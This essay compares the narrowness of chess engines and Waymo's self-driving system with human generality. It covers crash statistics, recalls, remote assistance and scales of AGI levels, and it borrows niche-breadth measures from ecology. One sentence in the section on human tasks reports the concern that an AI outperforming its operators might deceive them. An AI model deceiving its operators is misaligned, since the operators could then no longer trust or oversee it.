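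Self-driving cars are difficult to compare fairly with human drivers. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

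This is good evidence that Waymo's system is more capable than the average human driver on the streets where it operates, but much weaker evidence about how wide a range of conditions it can handle. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. A crash rate per mile also weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a system can do very badly in a rare situation and still have a very low crash rate.

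The record also covers many versions of the software, and the version on the road today has driven only a small part of the 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions. In the terms used for AlphaZero, the total mileage is better evidence about the training procedure, including its engineers, than about any one trained driver.

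### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its cities, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

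This was the second attempt to fix the same problem. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the company paused freeway trips that time too. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none of which led to a collision or an injury.

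Waymo has recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over closed lanes. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. This temporary remedy deals with the failure by making the domain smaller.

Eleven incidents in 40 days is about four per million rides, but most of those rides did not go near a freeway closure. We would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often human drivers make the same mistake, and the recall gives neither figure. Still, a person who has driven into one construction site by mistake will usually recognise the next one, even if the cones are in a different place. Waymo's first round of corrections did not carry over to enough of the new cases.

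A second recall concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. People know that an officer's instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November.

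Waymo's cars have had more trouble with school buses. In November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to keep the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the illegal passes happened after the update.

These failures resemble AlphaZero's trouble with fortresses, since they cluster in a few kinds of situation and fixing one case doesn't always fix similar ones. Unlike the fortress puzzles, motorway closures and school buses are part of ordinary driving, so a fair list of driving tasks would have to include them.

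### Remote assistance

When the software can't determine confidently how to proceed, it can request help from a person. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo explains that its remote agents answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the driving system can use or reject their answers. In a statement that The Autopian quotes, Waymo says the requests are often multiple-choice questions.

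Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving for its taxis, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its remote staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

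In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 Waymo cars, which were providing over 400,000 rides a week. Having 70 agents on duty around the clock adds up to 11,760 working hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The average help per ride must be lower still, because agents also have idle time and other duties. So the agents can't be secretly driving the cars, though a few rides could still need a lot of help.

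Nobody outside the companies knows how many rides need any help. Senator Markey's office asked seven of them, including Waymo, and all seven refused to disclose the number. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's success rate under a strict threshold that counts a ride as a success only when the software finishes it alone.

Remote help can also cause errors. All the companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

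Sometimes a person has to get into a self-driving car and drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to move a Waymo after a shooting in early 2026. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to turn off the automated driving. He then drove the car into a nearby parking garage.

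### New cities and snow

A self-driving service has to prepare for each new city before it can operate there, whereas a person who can drive in Los Angeles can drive to San Diego the same afternoon.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, describes much of the work of preparing for a new city. Staff study the local traffic laws and driving habits, update the software to match, and validate the system before any car drives there without a human. The cars also need detailed maps, which Waymo's software helps to keep up to date, and the local police and firefighters need to know how to deal with an empty car. Waymo says its technology is "highly transferable to new environments", so it presumably doesn't train a new system for each city, but it still has to find out where the existing one needs correcting.

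Permits add to the delay. Under California's new rules, a company must start with human safety drivers, and its cars must log 50,000 test miles before it can move to the next phase, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Waymo already had its permits when it applied to add San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, but it still had to wait. The DMV approved the larger area in November 2025, and the state's Public Utilities Commission approved the matching passenger safety plan nine months later, in its August 2026 *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. Most of those nine months went on paperwork, so the wait doesn't show how quickly the system adapts, which would require a separate measure of learning efficiency.

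Emergency officials can withdraw permission much faster, because the same rules let them order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Snow is a bigger change than a new city because it affects every stage of the system. It hides lane markings and kerbs from the cameras, and falling flakes reflect lidar pulses. Snow banks change the shape of a street that the map records as wide and clear. Pedestrians walk in the road because the pavement is blocked, so predictions have to change too. Then there is braking. The distance a car needs to stop from speed $v$ is roughly

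$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour the distance is about 13 metres on dry asphalt ($\mu$ around 0.7) and about 46 metres on packed snow ($\mu$ around 0.2). A gap that is safe in July is much too short in January, and the system can't see $\mu$ directly. It has to estimate friction from the weather and the way the wheels grip.

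Waymo can do part of the preparation in simulation. Its engineers can change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene with a written prompt, and the simulator generates matching camera and lidar data. In the announcement of its newest simulator, Waymo (2026) says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. But the value of driving in simulated snow depends on how accurate the simulator is, and Waymo itself insists that there is no substitute for miles on real roads.

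Waymo improves its driving software in a regular cycle. A program called the Critic reviews recorded drives and flags moments of poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, retrains the software on them, tests the result in the simulator and releases it if it passes a safety review. This automates a good deal of the reconfiguring that Goertzel treats as a symptom of narrowness, but the software in the car doesn't reconfigure itself alone, and Waymo's engineers still concentrate on the hardest cases.

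### Driving models built on language models

The VLM in Waymo's system raises a new question about narrowness: could a car keep some of the abilities its model had before it was trained to drive? The VLM is a version of Gemini, which learned from a huge variety of text and images before Waymo taught it to drive, whereas Stockfish's network has only processed chess positions.

EMMA, a Gemini-based research model that Waymo researchers presented in 2024, took this approach further than Waymo's taxis do. It planned a path directly from camera images and a route given as text. Its answers were also text, including the coordinates of the path and of the objects around the car. Training it on planning, finding objects and mapping the road together improved its results on all three tasks. But it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar and needed a lot of computing power.

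In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning along with a trajectory. Nvidia offered it as a teacher model, which other developers can train further and then use its outputs to train smaller models that are fast enough to run in a car.

Waymo does something similar for its working taxis. It trains large teacher models, then trains small student models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The company says vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own, so they supply hints to the faster parts of the system.

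Waymo also objects on safety grounds to letting one large model do everything. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo therefore uses a separate program to check every trajectory. Some competitors rely more heavily on a single end-to-end model, which would be simpler to build and might reach new cities faster. Design principles alone can't settle the dispute; that would take a comparable safety record from one of those competitors.

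Probably not much of Gemini's general ability survives in the car. Waymo's training rewards the student model for good driving, and nothing in it would preserve the ability to translate poetry or play chess. Small models also have less capacity to spare. But some general knowledge evidently does survive, because the burning-vehicle example depends on knowledge about fire that probably came from outside the driving data. Waymo's two accounts of the system describe only its driving. To find out what else remains, someone would have to attach a text output to the model in the car and ask it questions about other subjects.

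### The chessboard test and the boundary of the system

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone holding a chessboard in front of a self-driving car. The cameras record the board and the pieces, and the perception system probably registers a pedestrian holding a flat object. The planner keeps the car stationary until the person moves away. The system produces no legal chess move because its only outputs are trajectories and signals.

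As with the grandmaster limited to UCI commands, this failure alone proves little, because the tester has given the system no way to answer. A better interface wouldn't help Stockfish or the older style of driving software, which has separate modules for detecting pedestrians and tracking cars. It is unclear whether it would help a system that contains a descendant of Gemini. Gemini 4 Carbon plays chess at the level of a strong club player when it receives positions as text. The much smaller model in a car, after training on driving, might produce a legal move, an illegal one or something unrelated to chess. I doubt it would play a decent game, but this is a guess that someone could test.

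An easier way to make the car play chess is to put a chatbot in it. O'Reilly's example of a car with a chess bot for its passengers has become realistic, since Tesla began adding the chatbot Grok to its cars in 2025. With access to a camera, such a chatbot could look at the board and name a move. The car would then seem to pass the test, and it could also write a poem or explain a tax form.

Whether that makes the self-driving system less narrow depends on where we draw its boundary. One reasonable test is to remove a part and see what changes. The car drives exactly as before without the passenger chatbot, and the chatbot can still talk about chess when the driving software is disabled, so they are separate systems. Without the driving VLM, however, the car would handle burning vehicles and other strange scenes worse. By this test the VLM belongs to the self-driving system and the chatbot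 does not. A chatbot would become part of that system if it interpreted police instructions for the planner, but if it only passed on a destination, it would be more like a passenger giving directions.

It makes more sense to leave remote assistance agents out of the system and count each ride that needs them as one the software could not finish alone, even though the companies keep that number secret. The removal test suggests including the agents, because some cars would stop and stay stopped without them. But the agents are people who can also cook, hold a conversation and play chess. Including them would make the service a team of humans and machines, and comparing that team with humans would not measure how narrow the machine is.

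Whichever boundary we choose should also apply to the human. A driver with a phone can photograph a chessboard, send the position to Stockfish and play better than any grandmaster. If we don't credit her with Stockfish's skill, we shouldn't credit the self-driving system with the chatbot's.

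## Scales that take human performance as the standard

Researchers who call chess engines and self-driving systems narrow are usually comparing them with humans. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), contains the best-known scale based on this comparison.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate each system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance, and is rated as either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

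| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not rated | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
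| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a chess engine is compared with chess players. The scale doesn't distinguish between systems that outperform the best human, so Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 are both at Level 5, although one is clearly stronger.

The paper says that a car at SAE Level 5, which could drive wherever a typical human can, "would likely be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI". It doesn't rate any existing self-driving car.

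Waymo's cars are hard to place on this scale. Their injury crash rate is 82% below the human average, but we can't work out a percentile from an average alone. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years would have about two on average. With so few crashes per person, we can't tell from crash records which drivers are in the top 1%, or whether Waymo would be among them.

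The choice of tasks also depends on humans. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark made of tasks that people value. To show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Failing at something no human can do never counts against the system. Morris and colleagues allow that a superhuman general system might also have non-human skills, such as communicating with animals, but it would still need the human ones.

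They leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expect this share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent.

Typical adults would count as general only if the list of tasks favoured things that most adults can do. A woman who is average at everything she has learned, but has never learned chess, programming or Mandarin, would rank near the bottom among people with those skills. If most of the list consisted of such specialised skills, she would miss the "Competent" level, which requires the 50th percentile on most tasks.

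### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on this work but object to treating generality as binary. They argue that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or general the agent is, and they propose five levels of generality above zero.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
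| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive capabilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive tasks | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | |

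The scale's published ratings don't include a chess engine, but Stockfish fits G.1 for the same reasons as AlphaGo. AlphaZero's rating depends on whether we rate the trained chess player or the training procedure. The trained player fits G.1, while the training procedure, which also produced players of shogi and Go, fits G.2.

Waymo gets G.2 because it can do the tasks that driving and navigation require. This rating treats driving as one domain. Someone who counted the separate skills in a left turn as domains could argue for G.3. Driving probably looks like one domain partly because people learn it as one skill and get one licence for it.

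The first three levels above zero don't mention humans, but the top two do. An agent that mastered fifty domains, none of them human domains, could therefore rate no higher than G.3.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives each system a percentage score, with ten domains each counting for 10%: speed, vision, hearing, reasoning about new problems, mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

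"A Definition of AGI" does not score a chess engine or a self-driving car. Both would get 0%, or very close to it, if marked strictly, because the tests use questions in text, images or sound and require answers in similar forms, whereas Stockfish returns a move and a car returns a trajectory. Even planning, which sounds promising for a chess engine, is worth only 1%, and the sample task is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities with limited direct flights.

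A zero caused by the interface is weak evidence that the machine lacks an ability, as with the grandmaster we could reach only through UCI commands. A fairer estimate would give credit wherever the machine does something similar in its own domain. The table gives this credit generously, and another grader could easily add or remove a few points.

| Test item | What the machine does instead | Chess engine | Self-driving system |
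|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Searches for a move or chooses a trajectory | 1% | 1% |
| Comparing two things quickly | Compares positions or distances | 1% | 1% |
| Updating a list after a series of operations | Applies a list of moves to a position | 1% | 0 |
| Recognising images | Detects vehicles, people and signs | 0 | 1% |
| Remembering locations | Keeps track of its place on the map | 0 | 1% |
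| Finding a path through a picture | Finds a way through traffic | 0 | 1% |
| Searching a scene for a target | Looks for pedestrians | 0 | 1% |
| Simple reaction time | Brakes for an obstacle | 0 | 1% |
| Choice reaction time | Responds to the colour of a traffic light | 0 | 1% |
| **Total** | | **3%** | **8%** |

The car's vision-language model might earn more if someone gave it a text output.

Not everyone would score 100%. Inductive reasoning is worth 4%, and full marks require reaching the 90th percentile of a human population on a pattern-completion test, while anyone below the 50th gets nothing. Full marks in mathematics require some multivariable calculus. But an adult could lose thirty points on such requirements and still score far above a chess engine or a self-driving car.

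No choice of weights would change that order, because an ordinary adult can do every item in the table, at least roughly, and many others that neither machine can attempt. Each item also has a maximum score, so a chess engine gets no extra credit for searching millions of positions per second. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable, but their choice of domains already determines the order here.

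The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers collect many people's scores on many tests, look for groups of tests on which the scores rise and fall together, and infer an ability behind each group. All the scores came from humans, so the method could only find abilities in which humans differ from one another and could not have found others, such as echolocation.

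Hendrycks and colleagues also left out physical abilities such as motor skills, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body's sensors and actuators. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the ten-domain definition drops six physical or sensory ones. This matters for self-driving cars because the 16 include kinesthetic abilities, psychomotor abilities and psychomotor speed, which all have some bearing on driving.

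Suppose all 16 domains had equal weight and the car got full marks for those three, which is very generous because it can't even pick up a pencil. Its 8% on the original domains would shrink to 5%, and the three new domains would add almost 19%. The total would be about 24%, triple its original score, but people can do these things too and would still be well ahead.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain structure with preventing a system from passing on a favourable subset of abilities. Fixing the domains in advance also makes it harder to drop a task from the list once a machine succeeds at it, as happened with chess.

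The total is a weaker measure of breadth than the separate domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another when the scores are added up. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains and GPT-5 in only one. The totals, 27% and 57%, don't show this gain in breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting every domain score.

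### The European Union's legal test

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that supply such models have extra duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. The definition doesn't refer to humans, but it also gives no way to count distinct tasks.

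The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test that is easier to check. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its developers used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for generality and accepts that some models that meet the test may not be general-purpose, while some that don't meet it may be. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

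The Commission's examples of excluded models include one trained with $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the threshold, specifically to play chess or video games. It is excluded mainly because it can't generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission adds that if the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, this confirms that it isn't general-purpose.

None of the Commission's examples involves driving. A model that outputs only trajectories would presumably fail for the same reason as the chess-playing model. Nvidia's Alpamayo is harder to classify because it also generates text. The closest example is a model that only transcribes speech. The Commission excludes it, even if its training was large enough to pass the normal test, because transcription is a narrow set of tasks. A driving model that could write only about driving would probably be excluded too.

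The Commission gives language a special place because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. What chatbots can do supports this claim, but language is also how humans communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model that ran power stations, designed proteins and played a hundred different games without producing language would fail the normal test, though it could still qualify as an exception if someone judged its tasks distinct enough.

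### Why human tasks may still be the right ones

These scales have practical uses that don't depend on any theory of intelligence. A government that wants to know how many jobs a system could replace has to look at the work people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that more general agents could displace a wider part of the workforce, and that an agent's generality helps determine whether rules should cover one sector or many. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that policymakers struggle to write effective rules without empirical measures of progress. It proposes a fuller list of human cognitive abilities and better comparisons with human performance.

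Human abilities are also relevant to some safety questions. Morris and colleagues mention the risk that an AI able to outperform its human operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. The operators' abilities are the natural baseline for that risk. Stockfish doesn't raise this concern, because it is superhuman only at chess.

This is a good reason to measure human tasks, but it doesn't always justify the tasks these scales use. If the aim is to predict the effect on jobs, leaving out physical work, such as driving a taxi, is a serious omission. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict automation. They also list dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, such as one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen. A low score for breadth would therefore be poor evidence that a system was safe.

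Scales that take human performance as the standard cannot show that humans are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call it circular to define generality in human terms and then use humans as the example of it. If 100% means the abilities of a highly proficient adult, no agent can score higher than that adult, however many other things it can do.

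The scales are also unreliable for comparing two agents that are both unlike humans. A dolphin can't read or answer the questions, so under strict marking of the ten domains it would get about 0%, the same as Stockfish. Yet dolphins hunt, find their way by sound, raise their young and learn from each other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels separate the two better, since a dolphin could plausibly reach G.3 while Stockfish stays at G.1. The dolphin could go no higher, though, because the next level requires most of what humans do.

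## Counting tasks and the effects of actions

To compare agents as unlike humans as dolphins and chess engines, we need either a list of tasks that aren't all drawn from human life or a metric that doesn't use a list.

Given a list of tasks, the simplest metric is coverage, $B(\pi)$, which is the total weight $p(\mu)$ of the tasks on which a system reaches the success threshold.

The table below combines some everyday tasks with three that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say humans can't do. The human is an adult who drives and plays some chess.

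| Task | Chess engine | Self-driving system | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a competent game of chess | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beat any human at chess | Yes | No | No |
| Drive across a mapped city | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cook a meal | No | No | Yes |
| Hold a conversation | No | No | Yes |
| Talk to dolphins by echolocation | No | No | No |
| Work out a hundred digits of pi mentally | No | No | No |
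| Sense electric fields in water | No | No | No |

With equal weights, the human's coverage is 50%, the engine's is 25% and the car's is 12.5%. The last three tasks lower all three percentages without changing the order. If we added a thousand more tasks that none of the three can do, the human's coverage would drop to 0.4%, still twice the engine's. So humans can rank above the machines even on a list where they fail at nearly everything.

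The wording of a task can also change the result. Neither machine can talk to dolphins, but if the task were to find nearby objects from reflected signals, the car would pass with its lidar and radar. Most humans would fail, although some blind people learn to do it by clicking their tongues. The result also depends on what counts as the system. Stockfish has no command for calculating pi, but the computer it runs on could do it instantly with a different program. A tester who counted the whole computer would no longer be measuring a chess engine.

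### When one system can do everything another can

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights at all. Let $S(\pi)$ be the set of tasks that system $\pi$ can do, and suppose system Y can do everything that system X can do. Then

$$B(Y)-B(X)=\sum_{\mu\in S(Y)\setminus S(X)}p(\mu)\geq 0$$

because the shared tasks cancel out and leave only what Y can do and X can't. Weights are never negative, so Y is at least as general as X under every weighting. This rule is called set inclusion. The converse also holds: if X can do even one task that Y can't, someone could put all the weight on that task and X would come out ahead.

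In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) defines adaptability by inclusion, so one system is more adaptable than another if it completes a superset of the tasks the other completes. Bennett considers definitions based on human-level performance anthropocentric and thinks they can be quantified in too many ways. Inclusion avoids the second problem because it doesn't require weighting the tasks. However, he still uses a human benchmark to define AGI, as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

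Bennett also counts the body and the means of reaching the goal as part of a task. On a strict reading, a person who picks up a knight and an engine that prints "g1f3" would be performing different tasks, and neither task could include the other. To compare humans with machines by inclusion, we have to describe tasks by their results.

If the only chess task is to play a competent game, the human in the table can do everything that either machine can. She can also cook and hold a conversation, so no choice of weights can put a machine ahead of her. This is the best support that counting tasks can give Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim, because it doesn't depend on arbitrary weights. But it covers only people who can both play chess and drive. An adult who never learned chess can't do everything Stockfish can, even by this low standard.

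Inclusion fails once the list contains "beat any human at chess", because the engine passes and the human doesn't. It fails for cars too if the pass mark for driving is fewer than one injury crash per million miles, which Waymo's cars meet and the average human driver doesn't. On a detailed enough list, inclusion fails even for a pocket calculator, which multiplies two ten-digit numbers faster than anyone can read them.

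We then need weights. The engine overtakes the human when the tasks that only the engine can do have more weight than the tasks that only the human can do. Give superhuman chess a weight of $w$ and split the rest equally among the other seven tasks in the table. The human alone can do three of those seven, so the two draw level when

$$w=\tfrac{3}{7}(1-w),\qquad w=0.3$$

Above 30%, the engine ranks as more general than the human. The ranking reverses at $w=s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the share of the remaining weight on tasks that only the human can do.

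| Share of the remaining weight on tasks only the human can do | Weight on superhuman chess at which the ranking reverses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 3/7, as in the table of tasks | 30% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

The bottom row matters because Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human tasks are a tiny part of what an agent could face. On a list that reflected this, a weight of just 1% on superhuman chess could put the engine first, but that would be an odd amount to give one task on such a long list. Suppose there are a million tasks with equal weight, and only the human can do 10,000 of them. Superhuman chess would then need about 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary task to reverse the ranking. Someone could argue that chess deserves extra weight because its rules are short, since Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. Without a reason like that, the human will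 rank as broader under most weightings of a long and varied list, whatever one concludes from that.

### Breadth as entropy

Coverage needs a pass mark, which treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) proposed a measure of the "degree of generality" that would rigorously separate general AI from narrow AI. His later review, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), gives a formula without a pass mark for what he calls intellectual breadth.

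The formula uses contexts, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. Let $s_i$ be the agent's expected success in context $i$ per unit of computing resources, and let $w_i$ be the context's weight. The first step is to find the share of the agent's total weighted success that comes from each context. The second is to take the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

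$$P_i=\frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j},\qquad H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

The result is in bits. Here are three agents in eight equally weighted contexts, assuming they use the same resources in each.

| Agent | Breadth |
|---|---|
| Perfect in one context, no success in the others | 0 bits |
| 1% success in all eight | 3 bits |
| Perfect in one context, 1% success in the other seven | 0.53 bits |

The second agent gets the maximum even though it is very bad at every task. This is partly intentional, since Goertzel describes breadth as "largely orthogonal" to how capable the agent is. An evenly weak agent therefore counts as broad on this measure, although it is narrow when measured by coverage because it never reaches the pass mark.

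The third agent does as well as the second in seven contexts and far better in the eighth, yet its breadth, measured by entropy, is less than a fifth of the second's. Entropy therefore conflicts with the idea behind set inclusion. A woman who became a grandmaster while keeping all her other abilities would become narrower by this measure. That makes sense if narrowness means having lopsided abilities, but not if it means being able to do few things.

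Entropy also depends heavily on how we divide up the contexts. Suppose seven of the eight contexts are chess games with different openings, and the eighth is a conversation. The engine succeeds equally in the seven chess contexts, so its entropy is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, close to the maximum of 3. The table compares the engine with two human players, who both score 0.8 for conversation. The experienced player scores 0.3 in each chess context, and the beginner scores 0.05.

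| | Chess as seven contexts | Chess as one context |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2.81 bits | 0 bits |
| Experienced player | 2.88 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Beginner | 1.74 bits | 0.32 bits |

Both humans are broader than the engine if chess counts as one context, but if it counts as seven, the engine is well ahead of the beginner and almost level with the experienced player. The abilities of all three are the same in both columns. The formula allows either grouping, and chess players do study openings separately.

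Reducing the weights so that the seven openings together count only as much as conversation improves coverage as a measure but makes entropy worse. The engine's coverage falls from 87.5% to 50%, while any human who passes in all eight contexts still gets 100%. The engine's entropy stays at 2.8 bits, because all its success is in chess and is still divided equally among the seven openings. The experienced player's entropy drops from 2.88 bits to 1.61, below the engine's, because much more of her weighted success now comes from conversation. Only merging the openings into one context would help, so the result depends on how the tasks are grouped.

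Set inclusion is less sensitive than counting to how tasks are split. If a person can play a competent game from every opening, she can still do everything the engine can, whether chess is divided into seven openings or seven hundred. Splitting causes a problem only when it creates a task that the engine can do and she can't, such as finding a checkmate 30 moves deep.

### Specialists and generalists in ecology

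Ecologists have had the same argument about koalas. Koalas eat mostly eucalyptus leaves, and Virginia opossums eat almost anything. *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap* (Colwell and Futuyma, 1971) mentions a familiar sophistry that the koala is really a generalist on eucalyptus leaves and the opossum is a specialist on garbage. This conclusion depends on splitting leaves into many categories and putting all garbage into one, as with the chess openings.

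A common measure of niche breadth, the range of resources or conditions that a species uses, is the index that the ecologist Richard Levins proposed in 1968. If $p_j$ is the share of a species' food, or of its individuals, in category $j$, the index is

$$L=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

A species that uses only one category gets 1, and a species that uses $n$ categories equally gets $n$. To put this result, $L$, on a scale from 0 for an extreme specialist to 1 for an extreme generalist, ecologists calculate $(L-1)/(n-1)$. Because the formula has no human reference, we can use it to rank a lizard, a bacterium or a chess engine.

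Krebs (2021), in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, measures how varied the whiptail lizard's diet is, using field data on 19 kinds of food. Termites make up 30% of the diet, insect larvae 18% and beetles 17%. Levins's index is 5.83, or 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the entropy is 3.03 bits, or 0.71 of the maximum. The lizard therefore looks fairly specialised by Levins's index but fairly general by entropy. Krebs explains that the entropy formula gives more weight to rare foods and Levins's index to common ones.

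Krebs also lists the diet of the side-blotched lizard, and we can use the two diets to test the effect of grouping.

| Categories | Whiptail lizard | Side-blotched lizard |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 foods | 5.83 | 7.34 |
| Arthropods, vertebrates and plants | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The side-blotched lizard has a broader diet than the whiptail when food is divided into 19 categories, but the order reverses with three categories because the whiptail eats more vertebrates. Both groupings are biologically reasonable, and the diets are the same under each. According to *Niche Overlap*, indices that compare two species' niches can also give counterintuitive results when researchers add or remove categories.

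#### How ecologists choose the categories

Ecologists mostly choose categories to suit their question. Krebs lists several options, including the species or size of the food, types of habitat, natural units such as lakes or leaves, and randomly placed sample plots. He prefers resources that clearly matter to the organism, and stresses that researchers need to know its natural history. For lizards in Bermuda, the ecologist Thomas Schoener used three perch widths and three perch heights, in sun or shade. These categories were enough to show that the lizards use different parts of the habitat, so he didn't need finer ones.

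Recent studies differ in how many categories they use. *Ecological drivers of the colon cancer microbiome*, a 2026 study of gut bacteria, used two, normal tissue and tumour tissue, because the researchers wanted to know whether tumours change which bacteria can live in the tissue. *Habitat niche breadth predicts invasiveness in solitary ascidians*, a study of sea squirts, used six niches on plates the researchers had put in the sea.

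The dividing line between specialists and generalists varies just as much. *Growth-Associated Ecological Reorganization of the Gut Microbiota in Larimichthys crocea*, a 2026 study of a fish, classed bacteria with an index above 2 as generalists. The categories were 15 gut samples, and the researchers caution that the labels apply only within that set. *The role of dispersal mode and habitat specialization for metacommunity structure*, a study of beach invertebrates, had no accepted threshold to use. It ranked 22 kinds of animal by index and classed the lower half as specialists, including one with an index of 5. An index of 3 would therefore make a bacterium a generalist in the fish study but an invertebrate a specialist in the beach study.

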